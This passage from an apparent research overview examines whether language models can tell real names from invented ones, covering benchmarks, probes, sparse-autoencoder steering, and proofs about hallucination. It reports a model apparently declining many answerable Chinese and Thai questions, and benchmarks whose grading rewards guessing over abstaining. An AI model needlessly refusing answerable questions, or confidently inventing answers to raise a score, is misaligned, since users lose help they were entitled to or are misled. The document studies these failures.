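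The models probably did not simply misunderstand the languages. In a control test, translating the questions into English raised the score only from 21.1 to 25.5, while web search in the original language raised it to 25.9. Chen and colleagues found direct evidence in English for only 43 of the 913 questions in other languages, so a model trained mostly on English text would have had little chance to learn the answers.

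Models with similar overall results can also differ widely by language. Chen and colleagues score each language by combining the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly. By this measure, ByteDance's Doubao 2.0 Pro scored 55.7 in Chinese and 27.6 in Japanese, while GPT-5.5 scored 44.5 and 48.0. If a tester groups names by English page views, a name in the "obscure" band may therefore have appeared thousands of times in one model's training data and hardly at all in another's.

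Claude Opus 4.7 scored 68.9 in French but only 11.3 in Chinese and 16.9 in Thai. It probably declined to answer most of the Chinese and Thai questions, though Chen and colleagues treat the low scores as a collapse in cultural knowledge. Its predecessor, Opus 4.6, scored 43.9 in Chinese and 51.0 in Thai, and the newer model is unlikely to have lost so much of that knowledge. Opus 4.7 also abstained on 38.8% of all questions, more than enough to cover every Chinese and Thai question. If it did decline most of them, it was rejecting questions about real things that it could often have answered.

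### Real names taken for fakes

Models seldom reject famous real names. In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, Llama-3.3-70B judged every real name correctly, and its five errors were on four made-up names and a fictional one. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) used a similar test, in which the model had to continue a sentence with "real" or "fictional". For real entities, the average probability of "real" was between 0.946 and 0.963 for every model, including those trained on confident documents about invented things, so at most about one real name in nine can have fallen below one half.

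Obscure names are more at risk because models react to them much as they react to fakes, as Jung and Gonen found with *PhantomBench*. Post-training can make this worse. Badhe and colleagues describe how it can teach a model to hedge or abstain on obscure questions to avoid the penalty for a wrong answer.

The hardest real names are those of things newer than the training data, which Badhe and colleagues call the "New Tail". A model trained on text up to the end of 2024 has no more evidence for Claude Opus 5.5, a real model from 2026, than for a version number that Anthropic never used. The answer "I don't know of a model by that name" would be correct in both cases, while "There is no such model" would be correct only for the unused version number, and the model has no evidence to distinguish the two.

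This sometimes leads to stubborn mistakes. In November 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described trying Gemini 3 before its release. It kept denying that the year was 2025 and accused him of faking the articles he showed it as proof. Karpathy had forgotten to turn on web search, and the model corrected itself once he turned it on. This single anecdote is about a date and some news, so it doesn't show how often models reject new names.

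A tester could measure the rate fairly easily by collecting 100 festivals, prizes and products that first appeared after the model's training data ends, matching each with a fake of the same type, and asking the model about all 200 without web search. If the model has no information about the new names, it will call about the same share of both groups real, and d′ will be close to zero. A d′ clearly above zero would suggest that the training data runs later than the developer states, or that the fakes differ from real names in some way the model can detect.

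The important result would be how often the model calls a new name fake instead of saying that it doesn't know. A test that uses only fakes would reward both answers, but a model that flatly rejects 90% of fakes would probably also tell users that 90% of new festivals don't exist. To do well on both fakes and new names, the model has to abstain, and dates can help it decide when. If the question mentions a year after its training data ends, or the model has today's date, it can infer that the thing may be new.

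### Scores on hard facts in late 2026

The newest models have been getting better at not answering when they don't know. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test used in Anthropic's recent system cards, is a useful measure of this. It subtracts wrong answers from right ones, giving a score from −100 to 100. Its 6,000 questions come from academic and industry sources and cover 42 topics. When the test came out in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above 0, according to Artificial Analysis (2025), the company that runs it.

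In the October 2026 version, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026). This version leaves out questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so the improvement since 2025 is probably larger than the difference in scores. Leaked questions don't seem to explain the improvement, since scores on the published and secret questions differed by an average of only 0.2 points across 86 models.

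Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.1 reached their scores very differently. Fable 5.1 answered 68% of the questions correctly, the highest share of any model. Its net score of 46 implies that it answered about 22% wrongly and abstained or gave a partial answer on the other 10%. When it didn't give a fully correct answer, it gave a wrong one about 70% of the time. Gemini 4 Carbon did so 11% of the time. Together with its net score, that rate implies about 59% right answers and under 5% wrong ones.

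If the questions are like those in the test, a user can therefore expect an answer from Carbon to be right about 93% of the time, compared with 76% for Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 knows more, but the fact that it gives an answer is weaker evidence that it knows the answer. With the stricter penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, Carbon would score about 45 and Fable 5.1 about 2.

The rate of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right can mislead on its own. In an earlier version of its ranking, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, as the best by this measure, at 1%. A model that small can't know many of the answers, and it evidently abstained on nearly everything else. In the October version, Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4%. Since its net score was not among the top three, it can't have answered more than about 48% of the questions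 correctly, compared with 68% for Fable 5.1.

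## Recognition inside the model

A model can process a real name and a fake one differently and still answer about both in the same confident tone. *Contrastive Projection* (2026) gives an example from Phi-2, a small open model from Microsoft, completing sentences about the heights of mountains. For Mount Cook in New Zealand, it gave the correct height of 3,724 metres. For Mount Silverhorn, which doesn't exist, it gave about 2,800 metres. The model's uncertainty about the next token was almost the same in both cases (an entropy of 2.14 for the real mountain and 2.36 for the fake), so its output gave little sign that it had invented one of the numbers. Its internal activity distinguished the two more clearly, pointing to words such as "volcano" and "climbers" for Mount Cook but only to round numbers such as 1100 and 1200 for Mount Silverhorn.

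### Tools for reading a model

Zhang and colleagues' detector reads the model's hidden states, which are lists of numbers, one list for each token at each layer. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, each list has 2,304 numbers and there are 26 layers. Researchers often read the hidden state at the last token of a name, because the model works from left to right and has not processed the whole name before then.

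The simplest tool is a probe, a classifier that researchers train on the model's hidden states for names they have already labelled. A linear probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight and adds up the results, and a high total means "known" or "real". Probes are easy to train, but they will use any difference between the two groups of names, including an unintended one such as length.

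A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a separate network that learns to describe each hidden state as a mixture of a few patterns from a very long list, much as a musician can describe a chord by naming the notes in it. Researchers call these patterns latents or features. Many of them are active on text that has something obvious in common, such as a subject or a language. In symbols,

x ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

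where x is the hidden state, b is a fixed offset, each d is the direction of one latent (a list of numbers as long as x), and each a is how active that latent is. Training penalises both a poor reconstruction of x and a large number of active latents, so nearly all the a's are zero for any given token.

### Known and unknown names in Gemma

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used sparse autoencoders to look for latents that respond when a model recognises an entity. They took 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs from Wikidata and tested Gemma 2 on facts about each, such as a player's birthplace or a film's director. They labelled an entity "known" if the model got at least two facts right and "unknown" if it got them all wrong, and dropped the rest.

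These labels measure whether Gemma can recall facts about an entity, not whether the entity exists. The unknown entities also came from Wikidata, so they are real, but Gemma knew little about them. For example, Leo Barnhorst played in the NBA in the early 1950s, but Gemma 2 2B answered that he was born in Berlin. A latent that separates the two groups therefore doesn't detect fakes. The labels are also somewhat noisy, as Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge, because a model can guess some facts (such as a city's country from the sound of its name) and can know an entity without knowing the facts tested.

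For each latent, they then computed a separation score:

separation = share of known names on which it is active − share of unknown names on which it is active

A latent active on 80% of the known names and 5% of the unknown ones would score 0.75. Subtracting the known share from the unknown share instead finds latents for unknown names. To find latents that work for all four types of entity, they ranked latents by their lowest score across the types and chose the top one. They also excluded latents active on more than 2% of random tokens.

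The best scores rose through the early layers, peaked around layer 9 of Gemma 2 2B and then levelled off. The signal is therefore available in the middle layers, well before the model starts its answer. Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern.

The chosen latents can distinguish very similar names. The "known" latent is active on "12 Angry Men" and the "unknown" latent on "20 Angry Men", and they also separate "Yellow Submarine" from "Turquoise Submarine". The film titles are the more convincing pair because "20" is no more unusual a word than "12". The "unknown" latent is also active on "Michael Joordan", so it can respond to an unfamiliar spelling of a familiar name.

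Real names that are newer than the model are a useful check. Ferrando and colleagues collected 283 song titles released after the models' training data ended:

| Latent active on the title | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Unknown" | 53% | 55% | 76% |
| "Known" | 6% | 22% | 13.4% |

The latents mostly classify these songs as unknown. This is correct in that the model doesn't remember them, but it isn't evidence that the songs are fake, since all of them exist. The signal is also often missing. In Gemma 2 2B, at least 41% of the titles activated neither latent.

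### Changing the signal to change the answer

An active latent might have no effect on what the model does. To test this, researchers add the latent's direction to the hidden state while the model is working:

new x = x + αd

where α sets the strength. This is called steering. Ferrando and colleagues steered the chat version of Gemma 2 2B on 100 questions about unknown entities. With the "unknown" direction added, the model abstained on nearly all of them. The "known" direction made it abstain slightly less often than usual, and removing the "unknown" direction from the model's weights had a much larger effect of the same kind.

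Steering could also make the model respond wrongly where it had responded correctly. Adding the "unknown" direction made it decline to answer about a famous basketball player, while adding the "known" direction made it invent facts about Wilson Brown, a fake player it had previously declined to discuss.

These interventions are very strong, adding a direction about twice as large as the hidden state, and their effects were not always consistent. As the strength increased, the model's answer about Leo Barnhorst changed from stating that he was born in Berlin to stating that it had no access to such information, and then that it had found nothing about him. At a strength of 500, within the range the researchers had chosen, the answer described him as a professional soccer player. The effects were also weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and in Llama the "known" direction did not reduce abstention.

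The autoencoders came from the base model, which was not trained to decline questions, yet their directions changed how often the chat model abstained. This result does not depend much on the exact strength. Post-training seems to have used a distinction the model had already learned from predicting text.

The latents also affect how the model looks up facts. Attention heads are parts of the model that move information between tokens, and some of them retrieve facts about a named entity. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, one such head retrieves "Clippers" and "Raptors", two of his teams. These heads pay less attention to unknown names than to known ones. Adding the "unknown" direction to a known name weakened that attention, and adding the "known" direction to an unknown name strengthened it. In Gemma 2 2B, the "unknown" latent weakened attention significantly more than nine out of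 ten random latents did. In Gemma 2 9B, it had a significantly larger effect than only one of ten, although the second-best "unknown" latent had a larger effect than nine, so the mechanism is less certain in the larger model.

Gemma made little use of the signal when asked directly whether it knew a name. When the researchers asked "Are you sure you know…?" and required a yes or no, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown entities. Steering shifted the answers as expected, but adding the "known" direction to unknown names had only a slight effect. The question is close to the one in the title game, so a model can have a usable recognition signal and still do badly when a tester asks whether it knows a name.

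Ferrando and colleagues also looked for a signal of uncertainty that would predict wrong answers rather than unknown names. They used an older chat model, Gemma 2B, excluded the questions it declined to answer, and read its hidden state just before it began to answer. The best latent had an AUROC of 0.732, which makes it only a moderate guide to whether an answer is wrong. It is also active on news reports that the cause of a fire is still under investigation, so it seems to represent missing information in general.

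### Claude's default is to decline

Anthropic found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that lead to a "can't answer" response are active whenever a user asks a question. If the question is about something the model knows well, features for known entities suppress the "can't answer" features and the model answers. That is why Claude named Michael Jordan's sport but declined to name one for Michael Batkin, an invented person.

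To test the explanation, the researchers activated the "known answer" features during the question about Batkin, and Claude quite consistently claimed that he plays chess. When they suppressed the same features during the question about Jordan, Claude sometimes gave an uncertain answer such as "Hypothetical" instead of naming a sport.

The default also depends on the chat format. The same model continued "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball", much as a base model would, when it was given only those words and nothing marked them as a user's question.

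A moderately famous name can be riskier than an obscure one, because the model may recognise it without knowing enough to answer correctly. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, Claude named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. The features for known entities were active, though less strongly than for Jordan, and they suppressed the default refusal. When the researchers turned those features down far enough, Claude declined to name a paper. It also declined, without any intervention, when they asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher.

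The evidence comes from a small number of prompts, and Anthropic warns that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation. Activating the features for unknown names was not enough to make Claude decline the question about Jordan, which does not fit the explanation. Interventions that worked usually had to be much stronger than the features' natural activity, so the known-entity features are probably only part of the mechanism.

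### When the signal does not decide the answer

In *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026) studied Pythia, a family of base models that Ivgi and colleagues also used. They had a model replace real names with invented ones of a similar background, such as an Australian-sounding name for the cyclist Allan Peiper. Pythia's training text is public, so they could count how often a sample of the names appeared in it. Depending on the type of fact, the median real name appeared between 112 and 1,989 times, while the median invented name appeared at most twice.

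Probes separated real people from invented ones with an AUROC above 0.9 in models with more than two billion parameters. But the models completed sentences such as "… was born in" with a specific place for both. Srinivas and colleagues then compared the probabilities of a wrong specific answer and a safe general one, such as "a region in his country". The general answer was more probable in smaller models, but the wrong specific answer was more probable in larger ones.

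The gap between the internal signal and the answer is hardly surprising in a base model, which only continues text. It is more interesting in chat models, because their developers usually want them to abstain when they don't know.

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested ten chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Before a model wrote anything, they took the score of its most likely opening for an answer and subtracted the score of its most likely opening for an abstention, such as "I don't know". If this margin is zero or more, the model favours answering. The margin matched whether the model then answered or abstained in 97.6% of cases.

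The margins separated answerable from unanswerable questions with a mean AUROC of 0.81, but the models still favoured answering 27% of the unanswerable ones. Nguyen and colleagues traced the margin to a small set of components, typically about 5% of the model's total. Components that push towards answering tend to be in earlier layers, while those that push towards abstaining come later and are often too weak to reverse the decision.

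On the test questions, these models had almost no overall bias towards answering or abstaining. On average, they wrongly abstained on 32% of the answerable questions and answered about 30% of the unanswerable ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.0 and a c of about +0.03. The main problem was that the margins for answerable and unanswerable questions overlapped.

The margin used only part of the information available inside the models. A small classifier that used the components separately raised average accuracy from 69% to 81%. Wrong abstentions fell from 32% to 13%, but the accuracy figures imply that wrongly answered questions fell only from about 30% to 25%. Most of the improvement came from answering questions that the models had needlessly declined, rather than from preventing hallucinations.

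None of the study's three datasets tests fake names. One contains questions with no definite answer, another has passages that do not contain the answer, and the third has multi-step questions with a supporting document removed. In the last two, the model has to detect information missing from a text, rather than from its own memory as in the title game. The study is therefore good evidence about how a model can fail to abstain despite its uncertainty, but weak evidence about name recognition.

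### Fakes that sound real

In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) tested Gemma 2 2B on 50 questions about invented things, such as the capital of Norlandia, and 50 matched questions about real things. From layer 5 onwards, a linear probe separated the two groups perfectly (AUROC 1.000). Yet in one test, the model invented answers to about 70% of the questions about fakes. They conclude that detecting a fake and declining to answer about it are separate abilities.

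How far that conclusion reaches depends on the fakes. Galeone and colleagues describe all 50 fakes in the detection test as clearly nonexistent by name, and "Norlandia" certainly looks made up. They used a harder set only later, to test steering. It included 30 obvious fakes, such as Karvistan, and 30 subtle ones, such as the Treaty of Valmora, where nothing in the sound gives the fake away. (Valmora is even a real place in New Mexico.) Here is how often the model abstained on the fakes, and how often it answered correctly about real things:

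| Questions | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious fakes | 40% abstained | 73% abstained |
| Subtle fakes | 13% abstained | 60% abstained |
| Easy real facts | 100% correct | 100% correct |
| Less common real facts | 100% correct | 95% correct |
| Real names that sound invented | 60% correct | 60% correct |

Without steering, the model abstained on only four of the 30 subtle fakes. That could mean that it detected the others and failed to act, as the paper's title suggests, or that it never detected them. There is no separate detection score for the subtle fakes, so the perfect score on the first set cannot settle this. (An appendix lists the Treaty of Valmora among the detection fakes as well, which contradicts the main description, but a few subtle names in that set would not amount to a separate test.)

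The steering result is indirect evidence that the model processes subtle fakes differently from real names. The researchers added the same direction for every question, which made the model abstain much more often on the fakes but wrongly abstain on only one of 55 real questions. However, the model could already answer all 20 of the less common real questions without steering, so the result shows only that a steered model can still answer questions about facts it remembers well. A fairer comparison would use real treaties that the model had barely encountered, and those might have produced as many abstentions as the fake Treaty of Valmora.

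Galeone and colleagues emphasize the angle between the direction that detects fakes and the direction that leads a model to abstain. They express this angle as a cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The cosine stayed between 0.12 and 0.20 across four models, and they treat this range as a stable property of language models.

A simpler explanation is that the consistency across models may come largely from using the same word lists. Both directions are built from short lists of words that typically open cautious or confident answers, and the lists overlap. "I" is on the cautious side of both, "The" is on the confident side of both, and "It" is on opposite sides. If different words had unrelated directions of equal length, this overlap alone would produce a cosine of about 0.11 between the two directions.

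The behavioural evidence is better. A direction calculated from the model's own activity, without word lists, separated fakes from real things perfectly, but adding it to the hidden state made the model invent more answers. The direction built from word lists cut invented answers from about 70% to 40%. So a direction that detects fakes well does not necessarily make the model decline them. Behaviour also varied widely between models. Llama 3.2 1B declined every fake without steering, even though its cosine was only 0.20.

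### Recognition in Polish and Arabic

Most of these experiments used English. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, tested four Polish models, with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters, on athletes, cities, writers and musicians. Each type had 42 famous names, 42 obscure real ones and 42 fakes that follow the rules of Polish word formation. Including obscure real names allows a comparison that is missing from most other studies. These are the probe's results for athletes, with the range across the four models:

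| Comparison | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Famous and fake | 0.990–1.000 |
| Famous and obscure real | 0.998–1.000 |
| Obscure real and fake | 0.819–0.913 |

The probes separated famous athletes from obscure real ones just as easily as from fakes, so the near-perfect score in the first row mostly measures fame. The last row is closest to a hard title game. Brzezinka treats that row mainly as a sign that the probes can detect something about the invented names themselves, though it may also reflect some faint but real recognition.

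The signal did little to improve the models' answers. The smallest model got all five descriptions right for none of the 42 famous athletes, and the largest did so for 19, under a strict judge that also failed some answers for being cut off. Under a more lenient judge, the numbers were 6 and 33. Yet in 2,520 answers about famous, obscure and fake athletes, the models abstained only twice and hedged once.

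A probe trained on one type of entity usually worked on the others, with an average AUROC between 0.92 and 0.99 depending on the model. The largest drops involved cities, where the question began with "What is" instead of "Who is". When Brzezinka used one wording for both cities and writers, probes trained on writers recognised famous cities almost perfectly. A tester should therefore keep the wording constant, or the probe may learn about the question as well as the name.

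The evidence from Arabic is much more limited. In the base version of Gemma 2 2B, thousands of features are active for "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" but not for the same sentence about Michael Batkin. Adding them to the Batkin sentence at double strength raised the probability of "basketball" from 3.4% to 12.5%. In Arabic, adding the corresponding features at normal strength raised the probability of the word for "ball" from 18.7% to 28.0%, but double strength lowered it to 5.2%.

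Those features include whatever the model stores about Jordan, so adding them can supply the word "basketball" directly, without making Batkin any more familiar to the model. Removing them from the English sentence about Jordan did about as much damage as removing the same number of random features. The experiment shows that steering can work in Arabic within a narrower range, but not that the two languages share one recognition signal. In Arabic, too, the model can recognize a name without recalling the right facts about it. For example, its most likely answer for the city where the Eiffel Tower stands was Dubai.

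### Knowledge, frequency or odd spelling

A signal that separates real names from fakes might reflect what the model can recall about an entity, how often the name appeared in training, or merely how the name is spelled.

Spelling explains a good deal of the easiest results. Before the first layer runs, the model looks up a fixed list of numbers for each token. Using only the overall magnitude of these numbers, Galeone and colleagues correctly classified 83% of their names as real or fake. No recall can have happened by then, so a probe that scores well on names like "Norlandia" may mostly be detecting rare combinations of letters.

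Spelling can't be the whole explanation, because probes also separate famous from obscure real names. Brzezinka's models did so almost perfectly, and one attention head in Gemma 2 2B separated common from obscure real entities with an AUROC of 0.993. A stronger alternative explanation is that the probes detect how often a name appeared in the training text, not whether the model knows the entity. In the Pythia study, the probes did worst on people's birthplaces, the type of fact for which the invented names appeared most often in that text. This fits with probes responding to whether a string appeared in training, even if it referred to someone else.

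A better test of knowledge is whether the signal predicts correct answers among only famous names, and Brzezinka got mixed results on it. For the largest model, one probe separated athletes the model described correctly from those it got wrong, with an AUROC of 0.929, but the second group had only nine athletes. Several other probes did no better than a probe trained on shuffled labels. Like models' stated confidence, the internal signal seems to follow fame more closely than particular facts.

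Ferrando and colleagues concluded that their latents do not just respond to how predictable the last word of a name is. After "12 Angry", for instance, "Men" is easy to predict. They based this on the correlation between predictability and latent activity in Gemma 2 2B on ordinary web text, which was 0.067 for the "known" latent and zero for the "unknown" one.

The "known" latent's correlation of only 0.067 with predictability doesn't rule out a close connection between the two, because the latent is active on just 0.6% of tokens, and something that rare will have a low correlation either way. If the latent were simply on or off, this correlation would mean that the tokens on which it is active are almost 0.9 standard deviations more predictable than the rest. The result for the "unknown" latent is better evidence against such a connection, although the researchers noticed that this latent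 tends to be active on less predictable words. A stronger control would compare known and unknown names whose last words are equally predictable.

Any probe should also outperform a simpler classifier. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) found that, when models write their own answers, a classifier using ten simple features of the visible text matched or outperformed probes of the hidden state. To rule out such clues, the researchers built a task about an ant moving on a grid, in which the wrong answers look exactly like the right ones. A classifier given only the proposed answers scored 0.500, which is chance level. For names, the baseline can be the classifier that checks a list of 400 titles for giveaways, and a probe should be trusted only to the extent that it outperforms that classifier.

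The following comparisons would help to separate the explanations. Each column shows whether a signal based on that property alone would tell the two cases apart:

| Comparison | Spelling | Frequency | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous name and odd-sounding fake | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Famous name and obscure real name | Slightly | Yes | Yes |
| Obscure real name and well-matched fake | No | Slightly | Slightly |
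| Two equally common names, one with many known facts | No | No | Yes |
| The same invented name in two models, only one trained on facts about it | No | Yes | Yes |

Most of the near-perfect scores come from the first two rows, where several explanations predict the same result. The last row rules out spelling as an explanation, because the name is identical in both models. A researcher could invent 1,000 names, put a random half in one small model's training text and the other half in a second's, and check whether each model shows the signal for the names it was trained on and not for the others. Prato and colleagues have already trained small models on the diaries of invented people, so this experiment would be practical.

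The same experiment could separate frequency from recall by putting some names only in bare lists and others, equally often, in sentences that state facts about them. If the signal were equally strong for both groups, it would be detecting exposure, but if it were stronger for the names with facts, it would be detecting something closer to knowledge. All 1,000 names would be fake, so whether the named things exist could not explain either result.

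## Why models write names they could reject

Writing a reading list is harder than checking one. A model might reject *Tidewater Dreams* when a user asks whether the novel exists, yet write that title, or one like it, when asked for ten summer novels. This is partly due to pretraining and partly due to how developers train and grade models afterwards.

### From judging titles to generating them

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) proves that a base model must generate errors if its probabilities poorly separate valid text from errors. The proof starts with a finite set of plausible strings, such as titles. This set consists of |V| valid strings, which form the set V, and |E| errors, which form the set E. The training text contains only valid strings, some far more often than others.

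The Is-It-Valid problem is a title game on this set. Half of the strings come from the training text's distribution, so a title that the text mentions often also comes up often in the game. The other half are errors picked at random, each equally likely. The judge is the model's own probability of generating the string. If that probability is above 1/|E|, the string counts as valid, and otherwise it counts as an error. The result is

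err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

where

- err is the share of the model's output that consists of errors,
- err_iiv is the share of wrong verdicts in the Is-It-Valid problem,
- |V|/|E| is the number of valid strings for each error, and
- δ is a calibration gap, the difference between the share of the model's output that lies above the cutoff and the share of the training text that does.

Suppose there are a hundred fakes for every real title, 15% of the verdicts are wrong, and δ is 0.02. Then err is at least 2 × 0.15 − 0.01 − 0.02 = 0.27, so at least 27% of the titles the model generates are fake.

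The 27% is the sum of two groups of fakes, those the judge accepts and those it rejects. Suppose the judge accepts 5% of the fakes and rejects real titles that make up 25% of the training text, which averages to 15% wrong verdicts. Each accepted fake has a probability above the cutoff of 1/|E|, so together they make up at least 5% of the model's output. The share of output below the cutoff must be within 2 points of the training text's 25%, so it is at least 23%. Real titles below the cutoff each have a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they make up at most |V|/|E|, or 1%, of the output. Rejected fakes must make up the rest, which is at least 22%, and adding the 5% from accepted fakes gives at least 27%.

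The formula does not work with the error rate from an ordinary title game, because judging a title by the model's "yes" or "no" is different from judging it by the model's probability of writing it, and because a good tester uses matched fakes rather than random ones. For example, a chat model with 75% hits and 30% false alarms gives 27.5% wrong verdicts, but this does not show that at least 52% of the titles it writes are fake.

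The bound also works in only one direction, because a model can judge almost perfectly and still write many fakes. For example, with 10,000 real titles and a million fakes, a model could generate 1,000 of the fakes with a probability of 0.03% each and divide the rest of its output evenly among the real titles. Its probabilities would then lead to a wrong verdict only on those 1,000 fakes, or one verdict in 2,000, yet 30% of the titles it writes would be fake. A test with randomly chosen fakes would rarely include the ones this model writes.

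### Why pretraining leads to errors

A model can avoid all errors by always writing "I don't know" or by only repeating documents from its training text. Neither strategy achieves the goal of pretraining, which is to match the distribution of the text, including text the model has not seen.

Kalai and colleagues explain why pretraining tends to make δ small. If 72% of the training text lies above the cutoff but only 70% of the model's output does, slightly raising the probability of every string above the cutoff would improve the model's predictions. Training should make this easy improvement, which remains possible until δ is zero. A small δ is a weak requirement because it compares only the two shares at one cutoff, so a model can meet it without predicting individual titles well.

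A model that makes no errors must therefore have a large δ. OpenAI rejects the common claim that hallucinations are inevitable. A program could answer some questions from a database and a calculator, reply "I don't know" to everything else, and never hallucinate. It would predict text poorly, but post-training doesn't have to preserve good prediction. GPT-4, for example, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

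### Facts that appear once

For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, a base model's error rate depends on the share of those facts that appeared exactly once in training. If 20% of birthday facts appeared exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved the original version of this bound in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, and Kalai and colleagues extended it to cover questions and abstentions.

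The reasoning uses Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If one in five notices in a pile of birthday notices is about a person who appears nowhere else in the pile, then roughly one in five of the next notices will be about somebody new. A model that has read the pile can only guess the new person's birthday, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong.

The exact guarantee is weaker when there is little data. With a probability of at least 99%,

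err ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training examples, s is the share of them whose question appears only once with an answer, and m is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, here 364. With s at 20% and δ at zero, the guaranteed error rate is about 18% for 100 million examples and under 8% for a million. With 10,000 examples there is no guarantee at all.

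Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, found in simulations that hallucinations rose roughly in line with the share of facts seen once. They then gave extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the corpus. This worsened calibration and in some cases halved hallucinations, which is consistent with the δ in the formula.

Book titles fit this special case less well than birthdays do. An obituary may be the only text that gives somebody's date of birth, whereas a book's title recurs on the author's website, in publication lists and in other people's references. Few titles appear only once, so the bound is close to zero and gives no reason to expect invented books. Yet language models are notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that this may happen because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. That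 is plausible, but they don't test it. A village festival mentioned once in a single local newspaper is more like a birthday.

The special case also assumes that each question has one right answer. A request for a summer novel has thousands of right answers, and a model that had learned only ten novels could answer safely by naming one of them.

### Assumptions and objections

Real training text contains errors, and most facts can be written in several ways. Kalai and colleagues assume otherwise, but they expect both complications to produce more errors, so their lower bound on errors would still hold. Their assumption that every string is either valid or an error is harder to defend. "Possibly the Dock Hill strike, though I'm not sure" is neither a clear error nor an abstention, and a biography with one wrong date counts the same as one that is wrong throughout. They acknowledge that their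 categories are a simplification.

*Innovation* (2026) examines the assumptions behind the 2023 proof. The simplest form of that proof's bound gives no information once the corpus is large enough relative to the number of unseen facts, which leaves open the possibility of avoiding hallucinations just by collecting more text. Kalai and Vempala removed this limitation by adding an assumption about how probable the facts are. In the 2026 version, a larger N tightens the guarantee, but more text can also reduce s, because a fact that appeared once may appear again.

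People also disagree about what a hallucination is, as InfoQ's *OpenAI Study Investigates the Causes of LLM Hallucinations and Potential Solutions* (2025) notes. This matters less for the proof than for most work on the subject, because the proof applies to any chosen set of errors E, including one that contains only invented names.

The proof predicts errors only from calibrated base models. This limit is more serious for a user because the errors of chat models need a separate explanation.

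### Learning to verify before learning to produce

The proof uses a probability as the judge, but there is also direct evidence that models can verify facts they cannot produce. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) invented 150 facts and trained eight open models on ten rewordings of each. One fact was that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. As training went on, they asked the models what cures the disease, whether Hoibalbali does, and whether a wrong candidate does.

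All eight models learned to verify the facts before they could produce them. Guessing would explain some of this gap, since a guesser gets half of the yes-or-no questions right and almost none of the open ones. But verification was sometimes well above chance while the models produced hardly any correct answers. The gap usually closed with more training, though it never did for the smallest Phi-4 model. The training loss, which developers normally watch, didn't show when the gap opened or closed.

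A model at this stage is likely to write names that it could reject. When a user asks for the cure, the model has to put some name in the answer, and "Hoibalbali" is not yet probable enough for the model to generate it. It writes a wrong name instead, even though it might well have rejected that name if asked about it directly.

The gap widened again when Davidson and colleagues then trained the models on unrelated facts. The models' ability to produce the invented facts collapsed, while their ability to verify them declined more slowly and levelled off higher, especially in the larger models.

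The researchers also updated the fact by changing the answer in every training sentence, so that a different drug cured the disease. The models switched to producing the new answer but still accepted the old one as well. The new sentences never marked the old answer as wrong, and real news seldom does either. After a museum changes its director, a model that answers "yes" to a name may therefore be confirming someone who left years ago.

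Larger models show similar patterns on real facts. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 at low reasoning effort produced the right final score half the time, but when checking a given score, it accepted the right one 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. If these verdicts are independent, a model checking one right score and one wrong score would accept only the right one in 70% of cases and only the wrong one in 2.4%. Otherwise, it would accept both or neither. More reasoning did not meaningfully change how often models produced the right answer.

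Davidson and colleagues also asked which song held a given place in the weekly US chart. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 were better at rejecting a random song from the top ten than one that had held that place a week earlier or later. This resembles the trouble with updates, though the models may simply have confused neighbouring weeks.

These experiments added short, clear sentences to models that had already finished pretraining, so the timing may differ for facts scattered through ordinary web text. They also tested whether a model connects the right name with a fact, which requires more than recognising that the name is real.

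### Grading that rewards guessing

Post-training could teach a model to leave out names it isn't sure of. However, if a right answer gets one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" get zero, guessing can raise the model's score but never lower it. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives a little, but under its instructions an abstention may still score lower than a reasonable answer that contains some false statements. OpenAI points out that web search does not change the incentive, because guessing can still raise the score when the search finds nothing.

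A new run of SimpleQA shows how much difference a single instruction can make. Kalai and colleagues asked o4-mini and GPT-5-mini the questions as they stood, then again with a note that only right answers would earn credit and that the model should make its best guess:

| Model | Instruction | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | None | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | None | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
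| o4-mini | Guess if unsure | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
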